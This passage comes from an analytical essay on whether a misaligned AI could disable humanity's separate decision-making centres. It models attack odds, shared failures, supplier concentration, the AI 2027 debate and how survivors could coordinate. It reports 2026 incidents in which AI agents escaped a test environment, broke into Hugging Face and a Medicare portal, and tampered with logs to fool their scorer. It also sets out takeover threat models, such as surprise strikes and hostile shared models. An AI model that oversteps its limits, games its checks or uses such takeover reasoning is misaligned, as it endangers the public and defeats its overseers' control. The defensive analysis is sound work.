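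How many surviving centres an AI could tolerate also depends on what they can do. If stopping the AI would take three centres acting together, it could ignore two survivors. It might also ignore a government with no long-range weapons and no data centres on its soil, but it could hardly ignore the United States or the company that operates the computers it runs on.

### A shared weakness

The calculation so far treats each attack as a separate gamble. But several centres may use the same software or depend on the same supplier, so one flaw could disable them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Let *c* be the probability that the attacker can disable everyone through such a weakness. If it cannot, which happens with probability 1 − *c*, it has to disable the centres separately as before. Its total chance is

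*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*^*n*.

With *c* at 0.3 and *p* at 0.90, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.57 against nine centres and 0.30 against fifty. Going from fifty centres to a hundred would lower the attacker's chance by less than half a percentage point, because it cannot fall below *c*. Halving *c* to 0.15 would lower the attacker's chance against fifty centres from 0.30 to about 0.15. A large divided defender should therefore remove shared weaknesses before adding more centres that have them.

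Part of the increase from 0.39 to 0.57 occurs because the shared weakness also makes each centre easier to disable, raising the probability for a single centre from 0.90 to 0.93. If that probability stays at 0.90, so that the weakness only makes the centres more likely to fail together, the attacker's chance of disabling all nine is 0.47, which is still clearly higher than 0.39.

Centres that share no equipment may still fall together because they face the same attacker. Suppose people think an AI's *p* is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.80, which averages to just under 0.90. If they put that average into the basic formula, they get a 37 percent chance that all nine centres fall. The correct figure is 52 percent, the average of the 0.91 and 0.13 that the formula gives for the two values separately. An AI that is highly capable against one centre will probably be highly capable against all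 of them, and separate capitals and computer networks offer no protection against this kind of dependence.

### Striking everyone at the same moment

So far the formula has left out time. If an attacker disables the centres one after another, its early strikes may warn the rest. In peacetime, pimpale writes, Russia and China keep their mobile missile launchers in garrisons and most states keep only some of their missile submarines at sea. A warned government can send launchers and submarines out to hide. Similarly, a warned company might disconnect its servers, or a power operator might switch to manual control.

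Suppose an AI could disable each of nine centres with probability 0.95 if it struck them all by surprise. Its chance of disabling all nine would be 63 percent. Now suppose it struck one first and the other eight had time to prepare, which reduced its chance against each of them to 0.60. Its chance of disabling all nine would fall below 2 percent.

Nuclear submarines are particularly hard to disable all at once. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed whether AI could help one state disarm another. Winter-Levy compared the search for submarines to finding every needle in a haystack simultaneously, "with zero margin for error". Seawater blocks radar, natural noise drowns out a submarine's faint sounds, and the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles. One submarine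 may carry as many as 200 warheads, so if even one escaped, the attacker probably couldn't achieve a meaningful victory.

An AI that attacks through software might find timing easier, since malicious code can lie dormant in many networks and activate everywhere at a set time. But somebody may find the code before it activates. If the AI has a 2 percent chance of being caught at each centre, its chance of being caught at least once is about 17 percent with nine centres and 64 percent with fifty. A discovery helps the defenders only if whoever finds the code tells the others and they believe the warning. A government that found hostile code in its missile network might blame a rival state and keep the discovery secret.

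The attacker also cannot rehearse the attack on its real targets. Lalwani asked Rodriguez to imagine an adviser telling the American president that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president could not test the claim in advance, so ordering a strike would be a gamble. Winter-Levy described cheap ways for defenders to deepen such doubts, including jamming signals, feeding false data to sensors and playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Lalwani added that on land they can cover roads with netting and build dummy launchers. The attacker might see through the tricks it knows about and still miss others.

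An attacker's inability to rehearse against the real target is a serious obstacle. An engineer would need about 300 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a method works at least 99 percent of the time. The attacker can practise on copies and in simulations, but those contain only the defences it knows about. It may therefore be unable to tell whether its *p* is 0.99 or 0.95. Against nine independent centres, its chance of success would be 91 percent with the higher value and 63 percent with the lower.

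### Why the odds could still favour an AI

A far superior AI might have a *p* so close to 1 that the number of centres hardly matters. If *p* were 0.999, the attacker would disable all nine centres with probability 0.99 and all of fifty with probability 0.95. With 193 centres, one for each United Nations member, the probability would be 0.82. Having many centres therefore protects best against an attacker that is strong but makes mistakes.

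pimpale describes how a lead in AI could raise *p* against nuclear forces. By the mid-2030s, AI systems might automate so much engineering that the United States or China could afford satellites to track mobile launchers, very accurate small warheads and about 100,000 interceptors in space. Missiles from nearby submarines or from orbit could land before leaders had time to order a reply. pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to get this far, and could answer the defender's countermeasures faster than the defender could devise them.

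This scenario covers an attack on several centres in less detail than an attack on one. pimpale mentions that alliances might force the attacker to neutralise several arsenals at once, but largely leaves out the smaller nuclear states, citing lack of space and arguing that similar tactics would work against them. But each additional arsenal lowers the attacker's odds, because it has to be disabled at the same moment as the others and the attempt might fail. The attacker in the scenario also has the industry and armed forces of a superpower. An escaped AI would have to acquire these or find a method that needs fewer resources, and other states would notice anyone launching 100,000 interceptors.

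Some preparations are harder to see. Winter-Levy pointed out that a state could use AI to extract more from the intelligence it already collects, and its rivals might not know that it had made a breakthrough. If AI progress outpaced their ability to adapt, their forces could at times be unusually vulnerable. He still expected physics to limit a very fast-improving AI, and politics and bureaucracy to slow the state that used it. Governments have to test weapons, revise doctrine and worry about public opinion. An AI acting alone would face the same physical limits, but it would not have to persuade a legislature and might have no moral objection to a massacre. Some of the reassurance in the interview therefore applies only when humans control the attacker.

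The effective *n* may also be much smaller than the number of states and companies, because it counts only the centres whose survival could change the outcome, and these vary with the attack. If only the four nuclear-armed states known to keep missiles on high alert could respond in time, an attacker with a *p* of 0.90 would disable them all with probability 0.66. If the AI runs in one company's data centre, the decisive centres in the first hour might be that company and the local power operator, and the same attacker would disable both with probability 0.81. A larger *n* is not always better for people, because an AI that needs only one willing ally gets more chances to find one.

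Finally, an AI might accept losses that would deter a government. A president considering a first strike has to weigh the destruction of cities, and NATO's doctrine relies on that fear to make an adversary reluctant to gamble when it cannot predict how three governments will respond. An AI with copies in several countries could lose most of its machines and recover from the rest. A 39 percent chance of disabling all nine centres might be enough for such an AI, especially if it expected people to discover it within days.

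## Shared systems that could make separate centres fail together

Governments that take no orders from each other can still run their ministries on the same software. How much this weakens a divided defender depends on how networks and supply chains connect its centres.

### Baran's distributed network

In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, looked for a way to keep several hundred communication stations in contact after an enemy attack. In *On Distributed Communications* (1964), he compared three layouts. In a centralised network every station connects to one hub, so an attacker who destroys the hub cuts off every station. A decentralised network joins several of these stars together, and a few more hits would break it. In a distributed network the stations connect to their neighbours in a grid, so messages can take many routes.

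Baran simulated attacks on a grid of 18 by 18 stations in which each station was equally likely to be destroyed. He then counted the surviving stations in the largest group that remained connected. He treated stations outside that group as useless because he wanted the survivors to operate together. An attack that destroys 40 percent of the stations can leave at most 60 percent in contact, and Baran wanted to know how far short of that limit a network would fall.

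How well a network withstood attack depended on its number of links. With about three times the minimum needed to connect every station, it stayed close to the limit even under very heavy attack. Beyond three or four times the minimum, extra links helped little. Every network also had a breaking point, past which a slightly heavier attack quickly broke it apart.

Cutting such a network in half would take many weapons. If 32 links cross the line of the cut, the attacker has to break all 32, and a 90 percent chance of doing so requires a 99.7 percent chance of breaking each one. Baran calculated that this would take 288 weapons, or nine per link, if each weapon had an even chance of destroying its target. The attack would also fail if the attacker overlooked a single link.

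Baran also tested a simpler arrangement, in which each pair of stations could use only three separate routes chosen in advance. Communication suffered markedly even when stations and links were only slightly unreliable. A network that could use any surviving route did much better. This suggests that a few agreed hotlines would help governments less than the ability to pass messages through anyone who still answers.

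Baran (1962) stated in *On Distributed Communications Networks* that redundancy is fully effective only if damage to each part is more or less statistically independent of damage to the others. Three hundred stations with the same faulty switch would not meet that condition.

Baran's measure slightly understates what humanity's centres of decision could still do, because a government that has lost contact with all the others can still shut down a data centre on its own soil. But a government may ignore a warning from a rival, whereas Baran's stations would pass on any message they received.

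### Networks that depend on hubs

In many real networks, unlike Baran's grid, most nodes have only a few links and a small number of hubs have a great many. This pattern arises if a network keeps growing and new nodes are more likely to connect to nodes that already have many links. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, removed nodes from such networks, first at random and then starting with the best connected. They measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes, and the share of nodes they had to remove before the network broke into small fragments.

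| Network | Random removal | Removal of the best-connected nodes | Share of best-connected nodes whose removal breaks it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without hubs (10,000 nodes) | Paths lengthen steadily | About the same | 28% |
| Model with hubs (10,000 nodes) | No change after losing 5% | Path length doubles after losing 5% | 18% |
| Map of the Internet (6,209 nodes) | No change after losing 2.5% | Path length more than triples after losing 2.5% | About 3% |
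| Sample of the World Wide Web (325,729 pages) | Little change | Paths lengthen | 6.7% |

A random failure usually hits one of the many nodes with few links, so it has little effect on the rest of the network. An attacker who knows the layout can target the hubs, the few nodes with many links. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing fewer than 190 of them this way was enough to break the network into disconnected pieces.

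That result is less alarming than it looks, because each node on the map was a whole network, such as an Internet provider's, and an attacker would have to shut down almost 190 organisations. The map also dates from around 2000. The simulations show only which nodes can still reach each other, and a node that loses contact keeps working. A hub that supplies software can do more harm than one that carries messages, because its mistakes reach the customers' own machines.

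### A measured common-cause failure

CrowdStrike is an American company whose software watches its customers' computers for intruders. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a defective update that crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a bug in the program meant to check such updates let the faulty file through. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

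The CrowdStrike outage affected about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to large organisations that run critical services. CrowdStrike had only 15 percent of the market for security software in 2023, according to an estimate cited in Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

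The best figures on the damage come from Parametrix, an insurance firm that monitors cloud services. Its *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) covers the 500 largest American companies by revenue, except Microsoft. The outage hit 125 of them and cost them an estimated $5.4 billion in direct losses. It affected all six airlines on the list, about three quarters of the banks and healthcare companies, and 43 percent of the retailers and wholesalers. The 130 manufacturers together lost only $36 million.

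The airlines show how misleading it can be to assume that failures are independent. If each of the six had independently run the average company's 25 percent risk, all would have failed together about once in 4,000 such events. Companies in the same industry have similar needs and tend to buy from the same suppliers, so their failures cluster. Failures may cluster in the same way among states that buy equipment for the same purpose.

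BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown* explains that China largely escaped the 2024 CrowdStrike outage mainly because hardly anybody there uses the company's software. Chinese organisations are wary of an American security company that has often warned about Chinese hackers, and their government has pushed them to replace foreign computer systems with domestic ones. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei dominate the country's cloud market, and a local partner runs Microsoft's services there separately from the rest of the world. Those affected were mostly foreign businesses, including international hotel chains that could not check in their guests. A Gartner analyst quoted in NBC Chicago's *Here's why China was largely unaffected by Friday's IT outage* (2024) saw almost no effect on domestic public life.

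Apple and Linux computers kept working, as did Windows machines that were offline for the 78 minutes when the faulty update was available. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could choose to run an older one. But the small, frequent updates that described the latest threats went out to everyone at once, and customers could not delay them. CrowdStrike has since promised to stagger these updates too and to give customers more control over them.

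The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, and the company that caused it wanted to repair the damage and told everybody how. An attacker would choose a worse moment and try to hinder the repairs. But an organisation can lose its computers and still be able to make decisions. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* describes a hospital group that lost 45,000 computers and switched to paper records. It also cites a study that counted network disruptions at 759 hospitals. A government that lost its computers could still order its engineers to cut the power to a data centre, if its telephones worked.

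### Few suppliers of clouds, chips and AI

CrowdStrike had a modest share of its market, and other parts of the computer industry are far more concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 percent of the world market for cloud computing, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Their combined share of 61 percent is about the same as Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows for 2023, although the market has more than doubled in the past two years. Their share of public cloud services, in which many customers rent capacity on the same infrastructure, is larger, at 67 percent in early 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026).

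Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Most companies that design AI chips pay another company to make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of contract manufacturing for all kinds of chips in the second quarter of 2026, Focus Taiwan reported that September. TSMC faces some new competition in advanced chips, since Intel and Samsung both released chips made with the latest "2-nanometre" processes before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But demand from AI chip designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, is helping TSMC grow, and Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expected it to gain market share during the year.

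The loss of a chip factory would hardly matter on the first day of a war, because chips already in use would keep working, but it would matter if the war lasted years. A flaw in a widely used chip design or a failure at a large cloud provider could affect many centres on the first day.

A handful of American and Chinese companies develop the most capable AI models, and allies with separate military commands are turning to the same few suppliers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That year Britain signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and NATO bought a version of Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that helps officers interpret battlefield data and that American forces already used. A contract does not show how much an army depends on the product, and armed forces can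 change suppliers.

Market shares also don't show whether one supplier depends on another. If a ministry buys AI from two developers, both may rent computers from the same cloud provider and use chips from the same factory, so the ministry may be less safe than it feels. Some AI developers are also becoming cloud providers. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) reports that Anthropic, with a 2 percent share, and SpaceX/xAI, with 3 percent, have joined the ten largest cloud providers.

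### The same AI on both sides

Suppose two rival states use the same AI model to sort intelligence reports and protect their computer networks. They bought it through different contractors and have no agreement with each other. Allies who share a weapon system know what they share because their officials negotiated it, but these rivals may not know they share a model, and nobody has the job of asking what would happen if it failed them both.

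An outage would be the mildest failure, because both states would notice at once and could fall back on human analysts. A model that kept running but made the same mistake for both would be more dangerous. For instance, it might wrongly identify each state as the other's attacker. Officials might then trust the error more if an ally's analysts had reached the same conclusion using the same model, because they could mistake this for independent confirmation.

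In the worst case, the model is itself the misaligned AI. The attacker would then already be at work inside the centres that are supposed to resist it, and the number of models in use could matter more than the number of states. As a made-up example, suppose nine centres rely on three models, three centres to each. A hostile AI can take control of any one model with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and this disables every centre that relies on it. The probability that it disables all nine centres is then 0.125. That probability would be 0.002 if each centre had its own model, and 0.5 if they all used the same one. In the common-cause formula, a model that every centre relies on adds directly to *c*, the chance that one weakness disables them all.

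The example exaggerates the danger in one way, because a government that loses an AI tool can still function if it has people who can do the work. That protection will shrink if governments dismiss those people. The example also assumes that the three models fail independently. Developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so the models may have similar faults, and three suppliers might then offer little more protection than one.

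Some governments run models on their own computers, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, recommends running security software locally. Running a model locally prevents a distant supplier from switching it off, but if the original has a hidden fault, the local copy has it too.

### What remains separate

The systems that control nuclear weapons are probably the most separate. Nine governments built them in secret over several decades, and most had strong reasons not to buy the essential parts from a rival. The separation is incomplete, because the American system contains foreign components and there are doubts about Britain's reliance on American help. An attacker would still find it hard to disable Russian, Indian and North Korean command systems with one method. These systems are also old, which helps protect them against such an attack.

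China and the United States increasingly have separate technology stacks, meaning their own industries for everything from chips to AI models. China's is still small by world standards. Its largest chip maker, SMIC, had 5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026), and Alibaba has about 4 percent of the cloud market. But China does not need a large share of the world market to keep its own banks and airlines running. If each stack had an independent 30 percent chance of a disabling flaw, the chance of both failing would be only 9 percent. Having a local company operate Microsoft's services in China protects the country less than a domestic product would, because the company still runs Microsoft's software, including any flaws in it.

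A bad update cannot reach equipment that is not connected to anything. Many factories, pumping stations and military units have some, often because nobody has paid to replace it, and it varies from place to place because local authorities buy different models in different decades. This older equipment could keep basic services going, though usually at a lower capacity and only if somebody remembers how to operate it. Hospitals can schedule computer downtime as a drill, and a town could do the same with the computers that run its water supply. None of this helps against an attack that does not use computers, such as an engineered disease.

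### What diversity buys and what it costs

Using different systems makes centres less likely to all fail together, but it does not reduce the average number of failures. Suppose nine centres share a product that has a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year. All nine would fail together in about one year out of ten. If each centre instead used a different product with an independent 10 percent risk, the average number of failures would be the same. At least one centre would fail in 61 percent of years, but all nine would fail in the same year only about once in a billion years. A company that pays for every local failure may reasonably prefer the shared product, but for humanity as a whole, many small failures are much better than a single total one.

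The benefit of using several suppliers depends on how an organisation combines their systems. If an airline needs one supplier's booking system and another's check-in system to fly, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, the airline has a 19 percent chance of disruption. If either system could do both jobs, the chance would be 1 percent. Buying from several suppliers can therefore make a single centre weaker unless it keeps spare capacity, which requires money and trained staff every year.

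The second supplier may also have a worse product. A state that gives up the best security software to differ from its neighbours makes it less likely that they all fail together, but is more likely to fail itself. A shared supplier can repair its mistakes faster, too. CrowdStrike had to withdraw only one file, and Parametrix found that organisations relying on physical computers took longer to recover than those using cloud systems.

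Most of the benefit comes from the first few alternatives, much as with Baran's extra links. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of finding a disabling flaw in any one supplier's system, and the flaws are independent, its chance of disabling everyone falls to 9 percent with two suppliers, about 3 percent with three and under 1 percent with four. Going from one supplier to three is therefore worth a good deal of expense, unlike going from ten to twelve. Suppliers that copy each other's code or use the same chips should not count as separate.

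A capable AI would weaken the protection that comes from using different systems, because part of that protection is the effort attackers need to study each one. Human attackers concentrate on popular products because each new one takes them months to learn. An AI that could run thousands of copies of itself might examine a dozen systems as easily as a human team examines one. It would still have trouble with obscure equipment that it could not obtain for practice.

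Diversity can also make it harder for defenders to communicate, if their systems cannot exchange data. Baran's solution was to standardise the message and let the equipment vary. His network would have combined cheap microwave towers, telephone lines, television stations and satellites, all carrying blocks of data in the same format. Governments could similarly agree on a format for warnings about a dangerous AI while using different machines to send them. A common format could also have a flaw, but a short, simple format is easier to check than an operating system.

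## Surviving the first blow and winning afterwards

An attacker that overlooks one decision-making centre has failed to disarm humanity, but it may still win the war that follows. In July 2025 two writers publicly disagreed about how such a war would go while discussing AI 2027, a fictional forecast that a small group of researchers had released that April.

### The dispute over AI 2027

In the darker of the forecast's two endings, an American company wrongly believes its AI is safe, and the US government trusts the AI too. By 2030 an AI called Consensus-1 commands robots and factories in the United States and China. It spreads engineered diseases through major cities, and drones kill the few people who survive in bunkers or on submarines.

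Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the forecast gives one side the benefits of superhuman AI but assumes everyone else's defences stay the same. In its timeline, cancer and ageing are curable by 2029, yet people in 2030 are about as easy to infect as they are today. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by then, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters, ultraviolet lamps and sensors.

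He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, instant tests threefold, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold. A disease that each patient would otherwise pass to 15 others would then spread to fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would shrink. The estimate assumes that almost everyone has these protections and that the attacker has not designed the disease to get around them.

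Buterin makes a similar case about hacking. An AI that finds software flaws helps the attacker at first, but if developers have one too, they can find the flaws before releasing the software. To protect people from manipulation, he wants them to have an AI running on their own devices that checks what a more persuasive system tells them. He thinks it would be enough at first to equip politicians, civil servants and key company staff.

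All this works only if local authorities outside Consensus-1's control run physical security, Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's defences at once, and it has not persuaded people that defending themselves is pointless. Even then, Buterin expects a war fought with engineered diseases to be extremely dangerous, but he thinks a high chance that its attack would partly fail would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. This deterrent would work much better on an AI that can safely wait than on one that fears it will soon be discovered.

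Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), the forecast's lead author, replied a day later in comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. He concedes that a real conflict might look more like a messy war than a clean decapitation strike, and that Buterin's measures might prevent total defeat in one blow, but he denies that they would win the war. He argues that even if France's power grid and computer networks withstood every attack, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

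Kokotajlo also doubts that anyone would build the defences in time. He imagines the leading AI companies buying up, partnering with or crushing their competitors during 2028, leaving no trustworthy second-strongest AI to install the filters. Another commenter, abramdemski, added that the misaligned systems would be designing the defensive technology and could design it badly.

Tom Davidson, who was more hopeful, suggested that a company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could fund plenty of impressive projects and leave out the few that threatened its plans, because people would not agree on which omissions were suspicious. He also thought that defenders whose AI was six months behind would probably lose, while Davidson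 thought six months mattered little if new factories and equipment took years to build.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the forecast in a few pages. It was to begin with defensive work that people could start now, identify where events took a different course, and continue to about 2035. It also had to show how misaligned AIs that had won their leaders' trust still failed to take over. Kokotajlo predicted that writing it would expose problems, such as who would build the defensive tools before the AI began to obstruct them.

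Buterin does not seem to have written one, but a reader, Shanzson, did in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*. Shanzson shares Buterin's view that people may be better at coordinating and defending themselves than the forecast assumes, and expects at least one alarming event to frighten governments into regulating superintelligent AI so heavily that they almost ban it. This relies on people reacting before the decisive attack, so it does not really explain how France would win a war.

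### Who owns the factories

Kokotajlo's point about France is convincing in the AI 2027 scenario, where the AI controls much of American and Chinese industry before it attacks. It is less convincing if the AI has a modest lead and attacks because it might otherwise be discovered. Such an AI might control some data centres and hacked machinery, while the surviving governments still had most of the world's factories and soldiers.

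The survivors' advantage might not last. Suppose the AI starts with a tenth of their industrial output and doubles its own every six months, while theirs stays the same. It would catch up after about 20 months. If the survivors spent the first year arguing about who had attacked them, they would have about eight months left before the AI matched their output.

Buterin would rather protect potential victims than hunt down attackers. He fears that a powerful AI could take control of a central system for finding threats. Kokotajlo agrees that protection is better where it is possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they cannot put everybody in body armour. Air filters and secure software would keep survivors alive, but if the AI's industry kept growing, the survivors would eventually have to attack it.

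### What the survivors would need

Survivors have to notice the attack, work out who is behind it and warn each other. They also need a target they can reach, and if nobody can destroy it alone, they have to agree on what to do.

Sharing warnings could greatly improve the chance of stopping the AI if several governments must act together. Suppose five governments survive, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of noticing the attack, an 80 percent chance of then identifying the attacker, and an 80 percent chance of being able to hit its share of the targets. Each would have a 51 percent chance of managing all three. If any one government could stop the AI, the chance of success would be 97 percent, but if stopping it took all five, the chance would be under 4 percent. That would rise to 33 percent if every government learned who the attacker was as soon as one of them did, and believed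 it.

Finding a reachable target is hard. A government can switch off a data centre on its own soil, but in the AI 2027 case this would leave Consensus-1's factories in America and China running. France could fire nuclear missiles at those factories, but this would kill many of the people most able to sabotage them from inside. Survivors would be much better placed if some of them lived near the machines, so their location matters as well as their number.

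### A week to trace the attacker

Two incidents in 2026 give some evidence of how quickly people notice and trace an attack by AI systems. The systems were not trying to overpower anybody in either case, and their developer, OpenAI, had records of their actions. Tracing a hostile AI that hid its activity would probably take longer.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes earlier signs of trouble. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert on 5 July led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal system. Engineers took that system offline and blocked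 the routes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. Incident-response leaders did not realise how significant it was that the agents had been exchanging messages.

The agents reached the public internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used or who was running it.

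The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July another internal alert led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen login credentials that the investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, which is how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 21 July OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

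The victim found the intrusion within days, but the attacker wasn't identified until a week after the attack ended. Each company had half of the evidence, and they combined it during a routine request. If the victim had been a government, it might have spent that week suspecting a foreign intelligence service.

Forlini reports that the agents had also tampered with records of their own actions to fool the program that scored their test. Such tampering could mislead investigators who depend on these records, and a hostile AI would have more reason to do it.

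Hugging Face's defence gives some support to Buterin's case for local tools. The company first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker with leading commercial models over the internet, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then ran a freely downloadable model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes the model as Chinese and adds that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Having several independent suppliers thus let an American company use a rival country's model when its usual suppliers blocked its requests.

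### Three months to reach a prime minister

The second incident took much longer to come to light. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November to reconstruct what happened next.

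OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company notified the Australian government on 10 September by emailing the Medicare agency's inbox for tips from the public. Agency staff found the email in a routine check almost 36 hours later and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email.

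| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11 to 13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI links it to its own agent or agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Victim becomes aware of the intrusion | By 16 July, through its own monitoring | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |

The news took about 92 days after the intrusion to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took roughly 54 days to record the intrusion and 29 more to send the email, and the news then took nine days to move through the Australian government. Better detection would have shortened only the first 54 days, because somebody at OpenAI already knew about the intrusion during the other 38.

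Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had delayed because it wanted to establish more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said it had since learned that it was better to warn people with partial information, and he agreed that Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the email. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* describes several other cases in Australia, including improper access to a state health reporting system and a wildfire database.

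A developer may delay a warning because it could be wrong, embarrass the company, or reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it. In a war against an AI, that delay could use up the time in which survivors had the advantage. Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and Information Age reports that OpenAI would welcome one. Such a law would help most with the 29 days before the email, but it would not have led anyone to read the email sooner.

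### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a line for warnings of this kind. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' statements, both of which promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls them "SI incidents", for super intelligence, President Donald Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese version calls them "AI incidents". The governments also set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was due to meet by November.

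In November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to notify each other of serious incidents, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. The details were still unclear shortly before Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who wanted to know what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. A stolen model, an intrusion and a market crash might all qualify.

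It also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who raised a harder problem. If American AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese systems by accident, it is unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that the break-in was not deliberate, since a government that had attacked on purpose would also deny it. Washington could offer the agents' records as proof, but it might not want to show them to China, and China might suspect they were forged. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI needed days to be sure of the facts even with full access to its own systems.

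After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. If both governments kept to the agreement, an AI that deceived their computers would still have to deceive their officers before it could start a war between them.

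A working channel would be valuable because the two countries have most of the leading AI companies and much of the industry that a dangerous AI would try to control. However, the agreement covers only two centres. France, India and Australia would learn of a warning only if Washington or Beijing passed it on. If an attack disabled either government, the channel would stop working.

### Fighting together or separately

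Once survivors know whom they are fighting, they have to decide whether to combine their forces. Park and Tegmark (2023) model this choice mathematically in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*. They built the model for social movements, with artists, writers and others who want to stop AI from replacing them on one side, and companies and their supporters who want unrestricted use on the other. They also illustrate it with the coalitions against Napoleon, but do not apply it to survivors of an AI's first strike. The calculations below extend it to that case by treating each surviving centre, or each alliance under a joint command, as one part of the defence.

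The defenders consist of *m* equal parts and the attacker of *n* equal parts. The war is a series of battles, each between one part from each side. The defenders win the war once they are *n* battles ahead, and the attacker wins once it is *m* battles ahead. Mathematicians call this kind of process a gambler's ruin, after two players who keep betting until one runs out of money.

Let *s* be the attacker's total strength divided by the defenders' total strength. If the defenders' total is 1, each of their parts has a strength of 1/*m*, and each part of the attacker has *s*/*n*. The model assumes that each side's chance of winning a battle is proportional to the strength of the part it sends. The odds against the defenders in any battle are therefore

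*r* = (*s*/*n*) ÷ (1/*m*) = *sm*/*n*.

If *r* is 3, for example, the attacker is three times as likely to win the battle as the defenders. The probability that the defenders win the war, *q*, is then

*q* = (1 − *r*^*m*) / (1 − *r*^(*m* + *n*)).

If *r* is exactly 1, this formula would require dividing zero by zero, and the correct value is *q* = *m*/(*m* + *n*).

The table gives *q* for an attacker that acts as a single unit, so that *n* is 1.

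| Parts of the defence | Attacker has a fifth of the defenders' strength | Half | Equal strength | Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

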